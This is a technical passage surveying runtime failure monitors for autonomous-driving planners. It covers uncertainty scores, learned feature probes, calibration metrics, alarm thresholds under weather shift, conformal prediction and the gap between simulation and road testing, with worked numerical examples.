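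When an alarm replaced the plan with a cautious path, average progress along the route fell from 86.5% to 8.2%. This drop is also inconsistent with the published threshold, at which about 30% of frames raise an alarm. Replacing only those plans would have left progress at 56% or more, so the fallback must have acted far more often. The result does show that a fallback acting on most frames can greatly reduce the overall score, which fell from 90.3 to 64.2 even though the plans caused fewer collisions.

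Sima and colleagues got a larger improvement by reducing the planner's uncertainty. Before planning each frame, their system slightly changes the planner's weights in the direction that would have lowered Cluster Entropy on the last four frames. This raised the overall score to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. Over three training runs on a slightly different version of the benchmark, the method averaged 92.1 with Cluster Entropy and 91.9 with a different entropy measure, so the choice of measure matters little here. The plans did not control a car in a closed loop. Making a planner more decisive can also make it more confident in bad plans, and in one of the paper's examples, the adjustment fails to change a bad plan that the planner was already confident in.

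EnDfuser, the diffusion planner by Wintel and colleagues, generates many paths per frame, so the alternatives remain visible. It scored 70.1 on Longest6, a CARLA benchmark of long routes whose score combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The planner therefore drives competitively while producing a spread of paths, but the score doesn't measure whether that spread widens before a collision.

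### Probing the planner's internal features

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors to recognise the two seconds before each failure in closed-loop driving. The study ran three planners, UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer, on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA. Failures included collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route. The study used 132 routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing.

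The monitor is very small, with between 800 and 2,300 parameters. It gives each internal feature vector for a road user, the car itself or a piece of the map a linear risk score ℓ_n, then combines the N scores with

g = log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_n)]

An ordinary average could hide one dangerous vehicle among many harmless ones. If nine elements score −3 and one scores 3, the average is −2.4, which converts to a risk of 8%. The formula gives 0.72, or a risk of 67%. Dividing by N keeps the result from rising just because the scene contains more elements.

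The main competing method, temporal consistency, measures how much the planner's recent paths and controls change from step to step. As described, it needs no examples of failure, and it is the study's closest baseline to an uncertainty score. The next table compares the two methods at a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of safe frames. The average warning time counts a missed failure as zero.

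| Planner | Monitor | AUROC | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Learned probe | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Learned probe | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Learned probe | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

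The probe ranks frames better on all three planners, but it warns of clearly more failures only on UniAD. A single alarm at any point in the two seconds before a failure counts as a warning, which favours scores that fluctuate. One of the other baselines warned of 32% of failures on DriveTransformer even though its AUROC there was 0.496, no better than chance. Some of temporal consistency's successful warnings may also be due to chance. On DriveTransformer, the probe raised an alarm on 30% of individual frames before a failure, and temporal consistency did so on 14.5%.

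Liang and colleagues also ran their trained probes on 220 new routes with the thresholds fixed in advance. This is a more realistic test than the one in the table, where the team set the thresholds using the test routes. The probes warned of 69% to 72% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, they warned of 50% to 68% of failures. The study had no dropout or ensemble baseline, so it doesn't show whether the probes beat those methods.

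### Do monitors need the internal features?

A planner's internal features might predict failures only because they contain information that is also available outside the network, such as the car's speed. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this on VAD with the nuScenes recordings in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They trained one monitor on 512 numbers from inside the planner and another on 24 numbers describing the navigation command, the car's own motion and the path VAD had planned. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of bad plan.

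| Bad plan | Command, motion and path | Internal features | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average more than 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.924 | 0.868 | 0.917 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.703 | 0.705 | not given |
| Touches the road boundary | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.802 |

The 24 numbers predicted large deviations from the human path better, and adding the internal features gave no measurable gain. But a large deviation isn't necessarily dangerous, because at higher speeds small timing differences alone can put two safe paths more than two metres apart. The monitor receives the speed as an input, so it could predict such deviations without detecting danger. The monitors were equally mediocre at predicting closeness to other road users, which matters more for safety.

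A monitor can also achieve a good AUROC by detecting the type of situation. The audit found that VAD's heading differs from the human driver's mostly in turns, so the navigation command alone predicted large differences with an AUROC of 0.795. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. Collision monitors could similarly score well by detecting dense traffic, where close passes are common, so a count of nearby vehicles would be a useful baseline.

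Unfamiliarity was almost useless for predicting failures in this setting. Scores for how unusual VAD's image and scene features were had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53 for detecting plans that strayed more than two metres or collided. This fits the earlier argument that unfamiliarity and danger are different, although such scores have little to detect in recordings similar to the training data.

The audit's results don't fully agree with RiskMonitor's. On the same planner and recordings, RiskMonitor-T predicted approaches within one metre with an AUROC of 85%, using internal features alone. In the audit, Advani and colleagues got 70% for a similar outcome, even when they gave a monitor the features of 32 road users. The labels differ, with 12.8% of plans counted as too close in the audit and 7.7% in the RiskMonitor study. The audit's monitors may also have been too simple to extract the information.

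Both studies found the planner's explicit outputs valuable. Neither tested a learned monitor that has VAD's predicted paths for other road users but no internal features. RiskMonitor-G always had both, and none of the audit's 24 numbers described other vehicles. A monitor without internal features would be attractive because it could work with any planner that outputs these paths.

### Forecasting where the car will go

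Monitors that forecast the car's motion don't use the planner's internal features either. Foresee, the testing tool that looks for near misses in CARLA, calculates possible future positions of the tested car and checks whether they would lead to danger. It outperformed a failure predictor that the paper's abstract calls state of the art but doesn't name, so the comparison doesn't establish an advantage over dropout or ensembles. The comparison also counts the failures Foresee uncovered by altering scenarios, rather than those it predicted in a given drive.

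In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025) forecast a safety measure directly from the network's recent outputs and the driving conditions. They compared four forecasting models on a driving system and an aircraft system. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for time series, was the most accurate on both.

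Their forecasts are probability distributions, so they can be used to calculate the chance of crossing a safety limit. If the limit is one metre from the lane centre, the forecast is 0.6 metres, and the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the chance of crossing the limit is about 2%. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, it is 16%. If the forecast were zero, the same increase in standard deviation would barely change the chance. Steering variance can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't take into account how close the car is to the limit.

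### Labels or geometry

Unlike uncertainty scores, learned monitors need examples of failure. How hard these are to collect depends on what counts as a failure. RiskMonitor's training labels come from recordings in which people have marked the positions of other road users, so a computer can find plans that would collide without needing a real crash. With about 40 samples in each of the 700 training scenes, VAD's 7.7% rate would provide about 2,200 positive examples. If the label required actual contact and the rate were 0.35%, there would be about 100, or about ten if a better planner reduced that rate tenfold.

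Liang and colleagues needed examples of each planner failing in simulation, and today's planners fail often enough to provide them. Better planners will fail less often, even in simulation, and an engineer who retrains a planner may also have to retrain its monitor. A dropout score can still be computed after every retraining, and setting its threshold requires only data from ordinary driving. Engineers would still need labelled failures to test whether the alarm works.

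The nuScenes results suggest that raw variance did worse mainly because it ignores the other road users. On UniAD, the results of the ensemble vote, which uses no failure labels, are not significantly different from those of RiskMonitor-T, which uses them. In NeuroNCAP, a learned monitor that used only the planner's features for its own path had an AUROC of 64%, while the hand-written collision rule reached 80% without any training. Labels do help, since RiskMonitor-G has a higher AUROC than the rule on all four planners in the recorded drives. But a team without labelled failures would probably gain more from checking the planned path against the predicted traffic than from adding dropout passes.

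There is a stronger case for using uncertainty to predict failures that nobody thought to include in a monitor's training examples. A monitor trained on cars cutting in may not react to a fallen tree, whereas the members of an ensemble might disagree about it. None of the traffic experiments tests this properly. NeuroNCAP comes closest, because UniAD had trained only on ordinary recorded drives. Dropout did no better than chance there. Testing an ensemble whose members also have separately trained perception would be fairer.

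## Why calibration fails when conditions change

Grewal and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on sunny laps and then used them in rain, snow and fog. The false-alarm rate stays the same only if safe driving produces about the same uncertainty scores in the new conditions, and neither dropout nor an ensemble guarantees that. Better calibration, meaning closer agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error, may not solve this. Calibration is hard to maintain when conditions change, and it is slightly different from what an alarm needs, which is for scores during safe driving to stay about the same.

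### Calibration of a steering network

Suppose a network outputs a mean steering angle μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each image x. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ. The network is calibrated at this level if the correct angle falls inside the interval on 90% of images.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, apply the same idea to every level at once. For image t, let F_t⁻¹(p) be the angle below which the network puts a probability of p, and let y_t be the correct angle. The network is calibrated if, over many images,

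share of images with y_t ≤ F_t⁻¹(p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Their calibration error compares a set of stated levels p_j with the observed shares p̂_j:

Σ (p_j − p̂_j)²

If only 80 of 100 correct angles lie below the stated 95% quantile, that level adds (0.95 − 0.80)², or 0.0225, to the calibration error. The team randomly split each of eight small datasets into training and test examples and tried several methods on them. The calibration error averaged 0.146 for concrete dropout and 0.126 for deep ensembles. The uncertainty estimates from both methods were therefore inaccurate even though the test examples came from the same source as the training examples.

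A forecast can pass this test and still be useless. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecast is calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the overall distribution of answers. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) similarly notes that interval-based errors can be zero even when the predictions are statistically independent of the truth. In one experiment in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), predictions were paired with random uncertainties unrelated to the actual errors. After recalibration by the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, these uncertainties did almost as well on the interval test as ones that a network had properly learned.

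A stricter definition compares error with predicted variance:

E[(y − μ)² | σ²] = σ²

Among all the images with a stated standard deviation of 2°, the root mean squared error should be 2°. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) sets out, checks this by sorting the predictions into N bins by their stated standard deviation:

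ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

In each bin, RMV is the square root of the average predicted variance and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error.

The bins matter because overestimates and underestimates can otherwise cancel out, as *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) warns. Suppose half the predictions have a stated standard deviation of 1° and typical errors of 2°, while the other half have a stated standard deviation of 2° and typical errors of 1°. The average variance and the average squared error are both 2.5, so the network looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is most confident where its steering errors are largest. With one bin for each half, ENCE is ½ · (1/1 + 1/2), or 0.75.

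Even ENCE can be zero when σ is useless for predicting failures. If σ equals the overall root mean squared error for every image, it matches the observed error in every bin, but it could never set off an alarm because it never changes.

### Values, ranking and thresholds

A failure alarm needs scores that are higher for dangerous windows than for safe ones, and a threshold whose false-alarm rate stays the same when conditions change. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the threshold is fitted to them and scales with them.

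| Property | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated values | A stated spread of 2° goes with errors of about 2° | Interval coverage, ENCE |
| Correct ranking | Windows before failures score higher than safe ones | AUROC |
| Stable threshold | A 1% false-alarm rate stays near 1% in new conditions | False-alarm rate in each condition |

Grewal and colleagues used precision, recall, F3 and AUROC, none of which measures calibration. Their ensembles were trained on squared error alone and were probably poorly calibrated, but that doesn't make them worse alarms. The more serious gap is that the false positives apparently came only from sunny laps, so we can't tell from the study whether the thresholds held in bad weather.

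### One threshold in three kinds of weather

Suppose the highest score in each one-second window of safe, sunny driving follows a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1. The share of windows above a threshold t is

(1 + t) · e^(−t)

which is 1% at t = 6.64. The car then enters light fog, which it handles without difficulty but which doubles every score. The scale is now 2, so the share above the old threshold is (1 + 3.32) · e^(−3.32), or 15.6%. The driver gets a false alarm about every six seconds instead of every 100.

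A change in conditions can also lower the scores. In the one-weight dropout network described earlier, the variance grew with the square of the input, so a 30% loss of contrast would roughly halve it. With a scale of 0.5, the alarm would sound falsely only once in 11 hours, so it would seem excellent on a safe drive.

Suppose that in each kind of weather, scores before a failure are five times as high as scores in safe driving. The threshold stays at 6.64.

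| Conditions | Scale in safe driving | AUROC | False alarms per safe window | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 1 | 0.93 | 1% | 62% |
| Light fog | 2 | 0.93 | 15.6% | 86% |
| Low contrast | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.002% | 26% |

AUROC is the same in every row because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. The ranking is good throughout, but the threshold is nearly useless in fog and misses three quarters of the failures in low contrast.

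The same score can even suggest a coming failure in one condition and safe driving in another. In sunshine, scores near 6.64 are about eight times as common before a failure as in safe driving. In fog, they are about 0.6 times as common before a failure, so a score just over the threshold is weak evidence that the car is driving safely.

An experiment that compared failures in fog with laps in sunny weather would reveal none of this. Its AUROC would be 0.98, higher than in any single kind of weather, and its false-alarm rate would be the expected 1%.

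The doubling is hypothetical, but SelfOracle's false-alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% when the test used safe driving in changed conditions instead of the nominal laps. In the Gamma example, scores only a third higher would cause the same increase.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't prevent false alarms, because it matches the uncertainty score to the size of the steering error, while the alarm has to predict a failure of the whole car. If fog doubled the steering errors, a calibrated score should double too. But the car might still stay in its lane, because it can correct moderate errors a moment later, and any alarm triggered by the higher score would then be false.

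### Tests of calibration under shift

The classic measurements concern image classification rather than steering. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and added noise, at five strengths each.

A classifier's stated uncertainty is its confidence in the label it chose. Expected calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, computed within groups of predictions with similar confidence and then averaged over the groups. The table gives this error in percentage points for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ImageNet, a collection of larger ones. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered test sets exceeded. Temperature scaling recalibrates a network by making all its confidences more or less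 extreme by a single factor, which engineers fit on held-out clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout throughout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
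| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew, and methods that were well calibrated on clean images usually weren't on distorted ones. The ensembles' calibration worsened least. Making a single network twice as wide didn't help, so the ensembles' advantage isn't due to size alone. Five members were enough to get most of that advantage.

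Ensembles didn't do best on every task. When the team predicted clicks on advertisements after scrambling some of the input categories, the median error was 10.0 points for the ensemble, 9.7 for a single network and 8.5 for dropout. On a simple task with handwritten digits, mean-field variational inference did best under strong shift, but the team couldn't get it to work well on larger problems.

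In the table, last-layer dropout was no better than a single network on CIFAR-10. Ovadia and colleagues also found that it produced lower uncertainty than full dropout on altered and unfamiliar inputs. Repeating only the last layers is the main way to keep dropout's computation manageable in a large planner, and both Xiong and colleagues and Michelmore and colleagues relied on it. If the result holds for driving, last-layer dropout loses much of the sensitivity to new conditions that an alarm depends on.

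More recent driving tests mostly measure ranking. In the simulated emergencies that Xiong and colleagues used, dropout's ranking fell to chance level, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The emergencies differed from the recorded drives in both images and events, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop. Liang and colleagues came closer to checking threshold stability when they ran their probes on new routes with fixed thresholds. But their probes are learned monitors, and the new routes came from the same benchmark as the training routes. A comparable test for dropout or an ensemble would set the threshold on sunny roads and report the false-alarm rate separately for safe driving in rain, fog and darkness.

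### Why an accurate posterior doesn't help

A more accurate Bayesian posterior does not necessarily make a network more robust when conditions change. Dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty using crude substitutes for the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample posteriors far more faithfully than usual. The resulting networks beat even large deep ensembles in a range of evaluations on ordinary test data, but they were less robust under distribution shift than conventionally trained networks.

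*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) is about this problem. Covariate shift means the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. A single unit is enough to show how the problem can arise.

Take a unit near the end of a steering network that responds only to falling snow. Its output h is always zero in sunny training images. The network multiplies h by a weight w and adds the product to the steering command. Since h is zero throughout training, w never affects a prediction, and the training data say nothing about it. Its posterior is therefore exactly its prior. If the prior is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and h rises to 1 in snow, the unit adds a variance of

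0.1² · 1² = 0.01

to the command. That is 250 times the variance of the sunny frame in the earlier five-network example. The score would rise this much whether or not the snow made driving harder. A prior twice as wide would add 0.04 instead, with no change in the data.

The random weights also disturb the steering. Even when the steering command is averaged over ten samples, this unit would typically add an error of about 0.03. More samples would shrink that error, but for a unit deeper in the network, later non-linear layers would keep the noise from averaging out.

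Other estimators treat the same unit differently:

- **A single network** trained with weight decay shrinks w towards zero. It ignores the unit in snow and keeps steering as before, which may be why conventional training is more robust.
- **Dropout** with weight decay also ends up with w near zero. Switching the unit off then changes nothing, so the snow adds no variance, even if it is dangerous.
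- **A deep ensemble** without weight decay leaves w at its random starting value in each member. The members disagree in snow by an amount that depends on how the engineers chose those starting values.

So the same snowfall can raise the score a lot, moderately or not at all, and the training data have no influence on which. A unit that is completely inactive in sunshine is an extreme case. Real networks spread information over many units, and the sunny images constrain most of them to some extent. But the further conditions move from the training data, the more the score depends on the prior, the network's design and its starting weights.

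### Recalibration and retraining

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrate a trained network with held-out data. They record how often the correct answer falls below each stated quantile and relabel the quantile with that frequency. For example, if 80% of the answers fall below the stated 95% quantile, they relabel it as the 80% quantile. On their eight datasets, this cut the average calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network from 0.125 to 0.030. The method guarantees calibration only when there is plenty of held-out data from the same distribution as the future inputs.

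Recalibration becomes inaccurate when that distribution changes. Suppose a network outputs a standard deviation of 0.5° in sunshine, but its errors are typically 1°. Recalibration then doubles every standard deviation it outputs. In fog, the original network outputs 0.75°, but its errors are 3°. Recalibration raises the output to 1.5°, which is still half the actual error, and the 90% intervals contain the correct angle only 59% of the time. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) proposes the ratio of actual to predicted error as one of its measures for testing under shift. After recalibration, this ratio is 1 in sunshine and 2 in fog.

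The photographs showed the same pattern. Temperature scaling improved calibration a great deal under mild distortions and much less under severe ones. On the advertising data, it slightly raised the median calibration error, from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

Recalibration helps an alarm even less. If the predicted distributions are normal, it stretches or shrinks all the intervals at a given level by the same factor, so the order of the scores doesn't change. Once the engineer refits the threshold, the same windows set off the alarm as before.

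Retraining on new conditions, as in Stocco's 2021 framework, at least adds information. In the Gamma example, the simplest version of this adds safe foggy windows to the sunny ones and resets the threshold so that 1% of the mixture exceeds it.

| Share of fog in the mixture | Threshold | False alarms in fog | False alarms in sunshine | Failures caught in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 15.6% | 1% | 62% |
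| 5% | 7.5 | 11% | 0.5% | 56% |
| 50% | 11.7 | 2% | 0.01% | 32% |

Including fog in the calibration data barely helps unless there is a lot of it. A large amount fixes the false alarms in fog, but it also raises the threshold, which halves the share of failures the alarm catches in sunshine. Separate thresholds of 6.64 for sunshine and 13.28 for fog would avoid this trade-off, giving 1% false alarms and catching 62% of failures in both conditions. The car would then have to recognise fog reliably, and the engineers would need enough data from safe driving in every kind of weather to set each threshold. The original problem would return in any weather without its own threshold, such as snow.

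### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the ranks of recorded scores, without fitting a Gamma curve or any other. With n nominal windows and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 500 windows and a rate of 1%, k is 496, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score.

The proof assumes that the new window is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 501 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. It exceeds the fifth-highest recorded score only if it takes one of the top five ranks, which has probability 5/501, just under 1%. The same argument gives guaranteed intervals for steering predictions, with |y − μ|/σ as the score.

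This method improves on the fitted curve in that it doesn't extrapolate. With 500 windows, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A confidence level of 0.99999 would require 99,999 windows, or 28 hours of driving.

A change of weather breaks exchangeability. Foggy windows get a disproportionate share of the highest scores, so the orderings are no longer equally likely. In the Gamma example, the fifth-highest sunny score would be about 6.6, and about 16% of safe foggy windows would still exceed it. Correlation between neighbouring windows also breaks exchangeability.

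To correct for the shift, weighted conformal prediction weights each recorded window by the probability of its input in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. Suppose 5 of the 500 recorded windows are foggy and the car now drives only in fog. The 495 sunny windows get a weight of zero, leaving only five scores for setting the threshold. With five scores, the lowest false-alarm rate that a finite threshold can guarantee is one in six. Guaranteeing 1% requires an infinite threshold, so the alarm never sounds. If none of the recorded windows is foggy, reweighting cannot correct for the shift. The ratio of probabilities is also hard to estimate for camera images.

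Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the tolerated rate during the drive instead. Let e_t be 1 if the score in window t exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The rate for the next window is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where γ is a small step size. Each alarm lowers α_t and so raises the threshold, and each quiet window does the reverse. Adding up the steps over T windows gives

(average of e_t) − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

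The alarm can't sound when α_t is below 0 and always sounds when α_t is above 1, so α_t never goes far outside that range. The average alarm rate over T windows therefore differs from the target by at most about 1/(γT), regardless of the weather. With γ at 0.005, this bound falls to one percentage point after about 20,000 windows, or 5.6 hours.

That guarantee holds without exchangeability, but it isn't the one a driver wants. With a target of 1%, each alarm lowers α_t by 0.00495, and each second without an alarm raises it by only 0.00005. In the foggy example, a few alarms would push α_t below zero, and the alarm would then stay off for up to 99 seconds. The method also holds the alarm rate at 1% when the scores rise because the car is in real danger. To distinguish real danger from false alarms, it would need feedback after each alarm on whether the danger was real, and that feedback isn't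 available if the alarm has stopped the car.

### From the simulator to the road

Moving an alarm from a simulator to a real car is also a large change of conditions, because the images, the vehicle and the other road users all change at once. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveys 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures that would occur on the road, and flaws in the simulation cause failures that wouldn't occur there.

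About three quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and the road. Only 61 of the 235 use more than one kind of measure from among sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study may therefore show that simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the car behaves as it would on the road. An uncertainty alarm also requires safe driving to produce similar uncertainty scores in simulation and on the road.

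The same scenario can also be safe in one simulator and a failure in another. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones and trains a classifier to predict when both will give the same result. Its simple simulators replace sensor data with exact information about the surroundings, so they couldn't be used to test a camera-based uncertainty score.

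*Mind the Gap!* compared dropout scores on a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car with those in a matching simulation. The car drove at up to 5 km/h on an 11-metre indoor track. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each setting, so no network trained on simulated images was tested on real ones. Even so, the scores were significantly higher on the physical car. The effect size was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch, while the steering angles did not differ significantly. A threshold fitted in the simulation would have had a different false-alarm rate on the track, at least for Epoch.

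The car's limited memory made a fixed threshold even harder to transfer. The simulation used 64 dropout passes per frame, but the car could run only 16. This raises the sampling noise in the variance from about 18% to about 37%, by the formula given earlier. More noise produces higher peaks, so an alarm that uses the highest score in each window would sound more often even if nothing else had changed.

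The team then added 19 kinds of image distortion, each at five strengths, to the camera images from both the physical car and the simulation. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the 285 comparisons, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in the simulation in 15%.

The uncertainty scores were useful for choosing which tests to repeat on the physical car. Of 86 test configurations that the simulated car completed safely, 25 led to a failure on the real track. The team selected the 42 with above-median uncertainty in the simulation, and these included 21 of the 25 failures. Picking 42 at random would have found about 12. Skipping the other 44 would have saved nearly 13 hours of testing but missed 4 failures, or 16% of the total. The paper reports the missed failures as 5% because it divides by all 86 configurations.

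Higher scores in the simulation did go with failures on the track, which is encouraging evidence about ranking. But the scores were averaged over whole runs, and no threshold had to work in both settings, so the result isn't evidence that a runtime alarm would work.

Researchers have tried uncertainty-based collision prediction on physical vehicles, but only small ones. Michelmore and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kahn and colleagues, in which dropout and networks trained on resampled data helped a radio-controlled car and a drone predict and avoid collisions. They also cite a 2018 study that used an ensemble of Bayesian networks to drive a 1:5 scale car around an oval track. There appears to be no published test of a dropout or ensemble failure alarm on a full-size car. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from scaled cars alone don't establish how a full-size vehicle would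 behave.

Part of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires only safe driving, and 10,000 one-second windows, less than three hours of driving, should contain about 100 false alarms at a 1% rate. That would be enough to reset the threshold for one kind of weather if the windows were independent, but neighbouring windows are similar, so more driving would be needed. Recall is far harder to measure because it requires data from drives in which the car fails.
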